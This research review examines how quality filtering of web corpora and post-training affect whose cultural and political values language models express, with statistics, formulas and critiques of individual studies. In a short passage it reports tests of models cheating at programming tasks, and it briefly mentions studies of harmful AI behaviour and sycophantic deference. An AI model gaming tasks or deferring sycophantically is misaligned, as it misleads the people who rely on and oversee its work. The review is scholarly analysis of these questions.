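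For most of the quality classifiers, topic affected scores more than region did. Classifiers whose reference sets came from links on Reddit or Wikipedia scored news sites highly. The GPT-3 filter placed 38% of correspondents' pages in its top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. After accounting for topic, Lucy and colleagues found that Asian pages still had the lowest language-identification scores, so much of the regional loss seems to come from deciding which pages count as English. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. Filtering is therefore a poor explanation for Qi and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 fitted rich countries best, although GDP and income per head are different measures.

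These regional gaps are modest, but most of the tests removed only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes about nine tenths, and the gaps could be larger at that threshold. There is also some evidence that filters favor some areas within a country over others. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gururangan and others, which ran GPT-3's filter on American high school newspapers and found that those from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas were more likely to pass.

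Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied a dialect instead of a region. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. An automatic classifier labelled about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as African American Language but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a drop of more than thirtyfold. The researchers also tested 16 filters on pages from another web corpus, half labelled as African American Language and half as White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average.

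The labels are a serious problem for this study. Three native speakers of the dialect checked a sample of C4 documents that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of those to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. Since the test of 16 filters used pages with a probability of at least 0.8, it may partly have measured how filters treat spam. The direction of its result is probably still right. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb predicted African American tweets, Reddit and 4chan better than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which did better on Wikipedia and academic papers.

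Style alone can decide whether a page passes the filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, the same gap as between regions A and B in the example above. About 6% of the pages went from failing the threshold to passing, which is a lot for a filter that keeps about 9% of the text. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

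Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz partly answer the objection that rewriting a messy page as an encyclopedia article really does make it more educational. They had people score 100 pages using the same instructions as the large model. The people's scores were 0.77 points lower on average, so the large model used to train the filter probably scored pages too high. But the researchers had picked pages where rewriting made the most difference, so the average gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

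A filter that selects for style and topic also changes the settings in which people appear. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. In FineWeb, words for religions are unusually often near words about intimacy, as in "christian dating". The associations in FineWeb-Edu are more like those in a history or health textbook, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". People express many of their values when they write about dating, work or a family holiday, so losing such pages might affect a model's values more than its test scores.

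Developers often run separate filters for harmful content, and these can also remove text about particular groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. One filter, a list of banned sexual words used in making C4, flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one of the four had flagged. This does not mean that the list removes nearly every mention of Central Americans, because the rate leaves out sentences that no filter flagged. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they read, which suggests that these filters often remove harmless material.

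### Text in low-resource languages

Filtering English removes pages from a huge supply, but many other languages have only a small supply, and much of it isn't what it appears to be. Adding tokens in those languages therefore doesn't necessarily add local values.

*FineWeb2* (2025) extends FineWeb to 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them (70%), more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 474 have more than a thousand documents. Bible translations are useful for learning vocabulary and grammar, but *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on machine translation for 1,600 languages, warns that they cover few subjects and often use old and formal language. They also contain the same text in every language. A model that learned about hundreds of peoples mainly from their Bibles would have little evidence of how those peoples differ.

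Machine translation causes a similar problem. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes a Yiddish language model, includes an audit of the Yiddish part of the multilingual corpus mC4. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, usually because the page was one of many automatic versions of the same site. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. So more than half of the "Yiddish" documents were not written in Yiddish by Yiddish speakers. The rest included short fragments and multilingual pages.

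Some developers now produce translated text deliberately. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token collection of pretraining data machine-translated into 36 languages. This can be a reasonable choice, as earlier work on Basque and Indian languages found that translated data could compete with native data on standard tests of language understanding. But it could also make the narrowing of values worse. Translating an American advice column into Basque would raise the Basque share of the corpus without adding Basque speakers' own views. Token counts by language would then understate the imbalance in values.

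Careful filtering can make a corpus more local, though smaller. FineWeb2 found that when a language has a widely used close relative, text in the relative sometimes made up more than 90% of the corpus labeled as the smaller language. Its filter dropped documents that contained none of the smaller language's distinctive words, unless the web address suggested that they belonged. In a manual check of three languages, this made the corpora up to almost 30% more accurate. An educational filter might instead make a corpus less local, since a clean translation of an English encyclopedia article could easily outscore a forum post by a native speaker.

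### Evidence that filtering does little harm

The best recent evidence against this view comes from Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026). In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, they asked whether a filter built for English carries an English bias into other languages. They translated about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu filter, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They then trained models on the top 10% of pages in each language and compared them with models trained on text chosen by a filter built from native-language examples.

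The two filters gave nearly the same results. On INCLUDE, which has exam questions about particular regions, small models trained separately in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% with the adapted filter and 35.3% with the native one. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, larger multilingual models scored 61.6% and 61.4% respectively. A version of the filter trained only on English examples did somewhat worse, at 59.3%. Filtering didn't seem to harm regional knowledge. A small multilingual model scored 28.2% on INCLUDE when trained on unfiltered text and 29.1% with the adapted filter.

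This is fairly good evidence that an English-derived filter does not destroy cultural knowledge, but neither test measured values. The design also limits what the study could find. Taking the top 10% within each language leaves the balance between languages unchanged, so the effect in the table above could not appear. For the CulturalBench comparison, the researchers started from a model already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and changed only the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. Both filters also select knowledge-rich text, so they could share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

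Nait Saada and colleagues offer a different defence. They trained models on data filtered with several reference sets and at increasingly strict thresholds. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a school science test, but often did not make the models better at predicting the reference set, and sometimes made them worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. They concluded that filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and that the remaining pages don't particularly resemble the reference set. If most of what a filter removes is advertising and garbled text, it removes very few opinions.

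That argument explains why filtering raises test scores, but a filter can remove a lot of noise along with some groups' writing. Under the formula above, a page loses points for resembling the ordinary web, whether it resembles spam or everyday conversation. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the "quality" these classifiers capture is close to similarity of style or subject.

Developers may also need filters less in the future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl. Small models did better with filtered text, but larger models that trained for long enough reached a lower prediction error with unfiltered text. If this holds for the largest models, developers with enough computing power could keep far more of the web, including more writing by people whom filters now exclude.

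### The missing comparison of values

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare the values they express. *The FineWeb Datasets* and several later studies trained suitable pairs of models, but compared them only on benchmarks and on how well they predict various kinds of text. Asking these models the ten cultural-map questions would take little compute, but the models are small and might not answer surveys coherently.

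The closest evidence is about politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the two corpora used in successive stages of pretraining OLMo 3, an open model. The first corpus is broad and lightly filtered, and the second is smaller and more heavily filtered. They used language models to classify the English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The first corpus had 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one and the second had 1.66, so the more heavily filtered corpus was slightly more balanced. The share of documents with any political leaning fell from 6.0% in the first to 4.9% in the second.

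This is evidence against filtering having a large effect on political balance, and Ceron and colleagues suggest that differences in curation may matter little for a corpus's overall politics. But the two corpora also differ in their sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter. A left–right ratio would also leave out most of what the cultural map measures, such as attitudes to religion, authority and family. Ceron and colleagues did find a strong correlation (0.88) between the positions in training data and the models' positions across eight policy issues, so a filter that changed the mix of positions in the data would probably change the model's too.

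*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has the right design to test this view, but it studies a different kind of filter. It compares models trained with and without text that discusses AI, with extra examples of AI systems behaving well added to both training sets. Removing the text about AI made the pretrained models behave slightly better on tests of harmful behaviour, but the difference largely disappeared after post-training. A quality filter removes far more text and might have a more lasting effect. But even if filtering narrows a pretrained model's values, the assistant that people use may not show it.

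## The view that fine-tuning after pretraining does most of the narrowing

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone who writes online, and post-training teaches it to answer as a single assistant. On this view, post-training removes most of the range of values. There is good evidence that fine-tuning quickly changes a model's stated opinions, and a short calculation shows how training on people's rankings could turn a modest majority view into an almost universal answer. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning determines whose values the model ends up with. Part of the dispute with the coverage view is about whether "training data" includes the data developers use after pretraining.

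### How fast fine-tuning changes a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four pretrained models through post-training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and kept only those that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. This left 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic's questions to get the model's position on that topic. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92%.

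The researchers fine-tuned each model on two popular SFT datasets. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of practical tasks and answers that a language model wrote. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and this probability was within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training. With Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts reflected the datasets. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although nobody built either dataset to teach opinions about immigration.

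Training on WildChat shifts a model towards neutral answers, which narrows the range of views it expresses on divisive topics. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that WildChat users were talking to. If so, one company's decisions about how its chatbot should handle controversy can spread to any model trained on the chatbot's output.

The next stage, preference optimisation, changed the models less. The researchers used two common sets of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three common algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO. They concluded that this stage causes "minimal to no" drift in values, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for their figures. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised supportive answers on climate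 change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO's increase of 0.18 was larger than the 0.15 that the small Llama model had gained from Alpaca. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine combinations of algorithm and topic they tabulate, so the changes were not just noise.

To find out whether the data or the algorithms limited the drift, the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its SFT version. Preference optimisation can evidently change values substantially when the ranked answers express different values, but they rarely do in ordinary datasets.

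Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in 2026 for much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released versions. The two sets scored similarly on tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team warned against assuming the same of other model families. Its tests measured safety, not cultural values.

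Neither study varied the pretraining corpus, so neither can separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Google's SFT-only and released models shared the same pretraining, so comparing them shows only that the stages after SFT added little. Bhatia and colleagues showed that two SFT datasets shift one model in different directions, but they did not examine pretraining, which might matter just as much.

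### How training on rankings could sharpen a majority view

The way Bhatia and colleagues averaged their results would also miss one kind of narrowing. Suppose a model used to answer each question about immigration in favour half the time and against half the time. After training, it always answers half of the questions in favour and the other half against. Its average position is the same, but a user who repeats any question now gets only one view.

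Preference optimisation could plausibly cause narrowing of this kind. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of why models keep giving their characters the same names, cites earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced the variety of outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss to typicality bias, human raters' systematic preference for familiar text over novel alternatives. This finding led to "verbalized sampling", a prompting method that tries to recover the lost variety.

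The effect on a divided question follows from a standard formula. Most preference optimisation rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives the best possible outcome of such training as

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Now suppose that the possible answers are equally good in every other way, and that raters like an answer more the more typical it is, so that r(y) = α log π₀(y). Substituting this into the formula gives

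π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

The tuned distribution is therefore the original one raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. The power is 2 if α equals β, and 4 if α is three times β. A power of 2 raises the 65% default in the earlier two-group example to 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²), or 77.5%. The table shows the results for other splits.

| In favour before tuning | After tuning, power 2 | After tuning, power 4 |
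|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 65% | 77.5% | 92% |
| 75% | 90% | 99% |

An even split stays even, but any majority grows. At power 4, a view that 35% of the corpus expressed appears in only 8% of answers. Without the penalty, the power becomes infinite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that, in this limit, the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, regardless of minority preferences.

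Naming a country or group in the prompt would not prevent this. If 75% of a group opposes a policy and the prompt says that the speaker belongs to that group, a model tuned at power 2 opposes the policy 90% of the time. It gets the majority view right but exaggerates how common it is, as a stereotype does. This may partly explain why GPT-4o imitated Finns less accurately after Tao and colleagues told it that the respondent was Finnish. A model that gave the majority Finnish answer to every survey question would agree with the majority more often than most Finns do.

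The formula also fits an asymmetry in the *Value Drifts* results. DPO strongly reinforced stances that a model already leaned towards, but only partly reversed the others. If training makes an answer ten times as likely relative to the alternative, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 87%, while one that starts at 5% reaches 34%.

All this depends on what the raters reward. The derivation assumes that raters and the model find the same answers typical, but people presumably find an answer typical when it is common around them. Suppose the raters come from a community where the 35% answer is the usual one, and training on their rankings multiplies its odds against the other answer by four. Its share then rises to 68%, making it the majority answer. The choice of raters can therefore move a model's average as well as reduce its spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in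 LLMs* also does not establish that the tuned model's answers are more concentrated than people's own, and cautions that this depends on the reward and the starting model.

The missing views may still be in the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites earlier work on opinion surveys, where asking a model to describe the spread of answers was more accurate than asking it the question many times and counting the answers. The paper traces the failure of repeated sampling to post-training. Verbalized sampling uses the same gap. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this works for values as well as for opinion polls and stories, post-training has mostly changed the model's default answers, and much of what it learned about disagreement remains.

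### Which countries models name before and after tuning

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, compared models before and after post-training on a simpler matter, which country they pick as an example. They wrote 1,320 questions on subjects such as family values, food and politics that did not specify a place and told the model to choose one. They translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight chatbots. GPT-4o mini identified the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy in a manual check.

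The chatbots most often chose a country where the language of the question is official, doing so in 43% of answers from Command R and 78% from GPT-4o mini. Among the remaining answers, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even in English, the eight models together named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. On a simple version of the coverage view, the United States should have come out ahead, since so much English text comes from America.

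Coverage did seem to affect variety. The number of different countries the models named in a language correlated strongly with that language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). They named 157 countries on average in English and 38 in Amharic. This does not point specifically to pretraining, though, because languages with little web text probably have little post-training data too.

To find where the preference for Japan came from, the researchers tested the pretrained and tuned versions of eight open models, in English only. After tuning, the models named more countries (149 on average, up from 116) but spread their answers less evenly. On a scale where 1 means every country comes up equally often, evenness fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The researchers concluded that tuning sharply increases references to both the United States and Japan.

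Their figures support this for Japan but not for the United States. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in only four. The raw counts are also misleading, because the pretrained models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, compared with 13 after tuning. For every 100 questions they answered, the models named Japan 14 times before tuning and 26 times after. India fell from 14 to 7, and the United States from 28 to 26. The models' heavy use of American examples therefore comes from pretraining, as the coverage view would predict, but much of their frequent naming of Japan comes from tuning.

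The developers of the OLMo models release a version from each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. The table shows mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Country | Pretrained | After SFT | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
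| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |

Most of the change came with SFT, in line with *Value Drifts*. But SFT favoured America in one model and Japan in another, so it does not itself consistently favour one culture. Part of the change could come from the question format, because the pretrained models needed a prompt with worked examples. The researchers checked this by giving the tuned OLMo models the same prompt, and the models still often chose Japan and the United States.

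Nobody has explained why Japan benefits from SFT, but it doesn't seem to be because SFT prompts mention it most. Sahu and colleagues tagged Dolci, the SFT dataset from the OLMo 3 project, and found that India was the most common place in its cultural prompts. Yet after SFT, OLMo 3 named Japan four times as often as India. Perhaps the answers in the dataset favour Japan, or the model learned to pick a country that many people find distinctive. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and plenty of people might also choose Japan if asked for an interesting example.

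Other tests have found the more familiar default to English-speaking cultures. *DiSCo* (2026) had six tuned models choose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. The United Kingdom and the United States together received about 35% of the choices, roughly twice what an even split would give them. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B overwhelmingly defaulted to an English-speaking culture when the prompt did not specify one. Yet the tuned version of that model named Japan more often than the United States when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues told it to choose a place. Asking for an example is evidently different from asking a question that leaves the culture unstated, and a model that often mentions Japan does not necessarily reflect the values of people who live there.

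### How much cultural content each training stage contains

Another argument for this view is that post-training data has less cultural content than pretraining data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets for cultural content, counting even a reference to a holiday. They found such content in 65% of a sample from CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining corpus. Among post-training datasets, the share was 12% in Dolci, 18% in UltraFeedback and 0.8% in OpenThoughts, which is used to teach models to reason. They describe this as a consistent decline, and suggest that models may forget some of what they learned about cultures as they are trained on mathematics and code.

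The cultural share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci, even though UltraFeedback comes after SFT, because the two datasets have different mixes of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci prompts but only 4% of those in UltraFeedback, and hardly any of it is cultural in either. Within the humanities, the cultural share falls at each stage, from 88% to 49% to 36%. If both later datasets had the same mix of subjects as the CulturaX sample, their cultural shares would be about 26% for Dolci and 23% for UltraFeedback. The extra mathematics and code therefore account for a good part of the drop from 65% to 12%, but more than half of the drop remains after this adjustment.

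Some of what remains probably comes from the method. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents in the pretraining corpus but only users' prompts in the later datasets, and a web page of several hundred words is much more likely to mention a country or a festival than a one-line request. They reasonably expect a cultural prompt to lead to a cultural answer, but an answer can also express values when the prompt has no cultural marker. If someone asked how to tell their parents that they are moving out, the reply could treat independence as obviously good, and the tags would record no culture.

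The sampling of languages also raises the pretraining figure. The researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so English made up only about 12% of their sample, far below its share of Common Crawl. Adding languages to English increased the cultural share at first, before it levelled off. A sample with realistic proportions would therefore probably have a cultural share below 65%. The tags are also rough. On English items, the model's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.27, where 1 is perfect, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more.

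Comparing sets of prompts avoids the biggest of these problems. The researchers tagged ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using only what the users wrote. About 24% of the conversations had cultural content, twice the share in Dolci. By this measure, people bring up culture with chatbots much more often than SFT data prepares the models for. A dataset can have a much higher share, as the Aya Dataset shows. A multilingual community of volunteers wrote it, and 68% of its prompts had cultural content.

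None of this directly measures a change in values. A dataset that is mostly mathematics gives a model few opinions to copy, so it might leave the values from pretraining unchanged. The *Value Drifts* results suggest that the opinions in the relevant examples matter more than how common those examples are. WildChat moved models towards neutrality because it was neutral wherever it touched on a contested topic. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites.

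### The reply that post-training data is uneven too

A defender of the coverage view can accept most of these findings and reply that fine-tuning data is regionally imbalanced too. In an audit that covered post-training datasets, Longpre and colleagues found that North American and European organisations supplied 93% of the text. Sahu and colleagues found that a few places account for much of the cultural content in Dolci and that South America is poorly represented. If a model becomes more American during SFT, this may be because the SFT data is more American than the web.

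The Japanese-culture study contains some support for this reply that it doesn't discuss. After tuning, mentions of China rose from 134 to 642 across the three Qwen models, which Alibaba developed in China, and fell from 425 to 135 across the five others. The study describes tuning as a homogenising force that overrides where a model comes from, but tuning seems to have moved these two groups in different directions. The most natural explanation is that Alibaba's post-training data, or its instructions to the people who made that data, gave China more attention.

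*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also finds that training data affects how varied a model's outputs are. OLMo 3's developers post-trained it along three separate lines. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data, while RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Across 15 tasks, the same training method affected output variety differently in different lines. Developers therefore have some control over how much variety their models lose, and a claim that "post-training" narrows models is not very informative unless it specifies the data.

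The raters are another source of imbalance in preference data. UltraFeedback takes its rankings from AI models rather than from people. Bhatia and colleagues warn that relying on such data could leave out much of the diversity in human values. PRISM recruited people from many countries, but it has about 8,000 tagged items, compared with UltraFeedback's 62,000. Even a panel with raters from every country could be too small. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement about chatbot replies within each of the five countries they surveyed, so a few dozen raters from Brazil would be a poor guide to what Brazilians want. Training a model on the average of everyone's rankings would also discard the disagreement, however well the developer chose the raters.

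Better coverage does not stop this sharpening, which limits the coverage reply. Suppose group B makes up 80% of the world's population, and a developer rebalances the two-group corpus to match. The pretrained model now favours the policy 35% of the time, exactly matching the share of people who favour it. If raters everywhere prefer typical answers and the power is 4, the finished assistant favours the policy only 8% of the time. Its usual answer agrees with most people, but the 35% who favour the policy would hardly ever hear their own view from it.

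## The view that no mix of data can settle whose values a model should express

Rebalancing a corpus to match the world's population gives every person equal weight. That choice is defensible, but it is moral and political, and nothing in the data requires it. On this view, a developer must decide whose values a model should express before anyone can judge whether its corpus is balanced. The point about weights is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much it limits what better data can do, because some corpora are unbalanced by almost any standard.

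### Why "balanced" has no single meaning

Suppose people in three countries use the same model, and support for some policy differs by country. The last three columns show the weight each country gets under three rules.

| Country | Population | Support | By population | Equal | By share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 million | 30% | 90% | 33% | 20% |
| Medium | 100 million | 80% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
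| Small | 10 million | 90% | 1% | 33% | 30% |
| Overall support | | | 35% | 67% | 73% |

Overall support is the sum of each country's support multiplied by its weight:

overall support = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

A developer could call any of these results balanced. Weighting by population counts each person once, weighting countries equally stops the largest from outvoting the rest, and weighting by text counts each document once. Yet the weighted majority opposes the policy under the first rule and supports it under the other two. Other weights could produce any figure from 30% to 90%.

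Equal weighting also depends on where the borders are. If the large country split into four and nobody changed their mind, equal weighting would give 48% instead of 67%, reversing the majority. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same point about any system that averages several perspectives. They add that recovering a population's real frequencies, protecting minorities and helping the worst-served group may each justify a different rule.

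Researchers must choose whose values count even when they only measure a model's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten chatbots' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. It did not weight the countries by population, because the largest would have dominated the results.

Letting people vote on a model's answers doesn't avoid the problem. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a democratic procedure for updating a model's values, acknowledges that choosing the jurors, the questions and the voting rule all involve moral judgements. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give a formula that covers a range of voting rules:

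W = (average of uᵢ^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α)).

Here uᵢ is juror i's rating of an answer, and α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied jurors. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose nine jurors rate answer X at 9 and answer Y at 7, while a tenth rates X at 1 and Y at 6. At α = 0, X wins by 8.2 to 6.9. At α = 2, Y wins by 6.9 to 5.0. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to choose α.

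### Three aims and the data each would need

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values. A developer would need different data for each.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. They suggest finding these answers by surveying people and dropping any answer with too little support. The training data would need enough text for the model to explain each view well, but the proportions between views would matter much less. In the three-country example, both sides have at least 27% support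 under every rule, so the model should always present both.

The weights still affect which views pass the threshold. If 90% of people in the small country hold a view and nobody elsewhere does, its support is 0.8% when all people count equally and 30% when countries count equally. A threshold of 5% would exclude the view under the first rule and include it under the second.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully adopt a particular group's view or a set of values on request. Scarce data is a bigger obstacle to this than imbalanced data, because the request identifies the group. Someone must still decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can encourage stereotypes. Steering also doesn't settle how the model should answer by default, and most people probably don't tell a chatbot whose values to use.

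Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This aim depends most directly on the model's weights. Sorensen and colleagues suggest more pretraining data from the target population should help. But they ask who the target population would be for a general chatbot, and point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

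Even a corpus with the right proportions might not be enough. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and tuned versions of several models that are now old with survey answers from the United States, Germany and Japan. Every tuned model was further from all three countries' answers than its pretrained version was. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions of answers, Gemma's distance from Americans rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after it, and its distance from Japanese people rose from 0.33 to 0.51.

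A developer cannot fully achieve all three aims in the same answer. A model that matches the population in the example would support the policy in 35% of conversations and oppose it in the rest, so someone who asked once would hear only one side. An Overton-pluralistic model would give both sides every time, but nobody could tell from its answers which side was more popular.

### The trade-off with human rights

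A corpus that better reflects what people around the world believe will also contain more beliefs that many people consider unjust. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tried to measure this trade-off. They asked five models, all now old, questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in each country. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer breached any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To reflect more than one tradition, the researchers repeated the test with regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

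They report that BLOOM and Qwen, the models least aligned with WEIRD values, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that breached human rights, especially on gender and equality. The table gives the percentage of answers that breached each document. The "Western" column gives the rank correlation between whether a country is Western and how closely the model's answers resemble those of its people, so a higher number means the model's answers lean more Western.

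| Model | Western | Universal Declaration | ASEAN Declaration | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The gap of 2 to 4 percentage points is relative to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was slightly more Western, but on the Universal Declaration it did only 0.1 points better than Qwen and 1.7 points better than BLOOM. BLOOM breached all three regional charters slightly less often than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, one of the paper's examples of a breach. The five models also differ in size and post-training, so these results are weak evidence that less Western values led to more breaches.

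The scoring is also rough. In a check of 150 answers, the judges were right 91% of the time. But they flagged only about 14% of all answers, so a judge that never flagged anything might have been right nearly as often. They also counted GPT-4's answer that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates as a breach, though it is a factual claim, not an endorsement.

The survey answers are better evidence of a trade-off. In New Zealand, 91% of people said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched the Tajik answers would usually not condemn wife-beating outright.

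One response is that some convergence between models is desirable. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that a model should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful everywhere, and should adapt to local values only within those limits. It could adapt its advice to individualist or collectivist users, but it should not help anyone arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal. They point out that a great many people hold views that AI companies publicly reject, citing a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Some of their other evidence is weaker. Roughly nine in ten people in Jordan and three nearby countries say that getting a job through connections is common, but they may be complaining about the practice rather than approving of it.

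Kazeev and Phan's four requirements don't clearly cover the cases that worried Zhou and colleagues. They answer the charge of cultural bias by saying that each requirement can be checked against something other than public opinion, as accuracy can be checked against the facts, whereas views on gender roles cannot. But if so, a model could meet all four requirements and still say that a husband should always know where his wife is. Ruling this out takes a further commitment to equality, which is the kind of value that people dispute.

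Other researchers object to the standard used to judge models' values. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) warns that AI systems can present Western knowledge and values as universal. It discusses work that starts from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are understood through their relationships with others. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) applies a similar criticism to tests of whether a model changes its position for good reasons. If one research community designs the test, it will tend to count deference to its own standards as principled and deference to other traditions as giving in.

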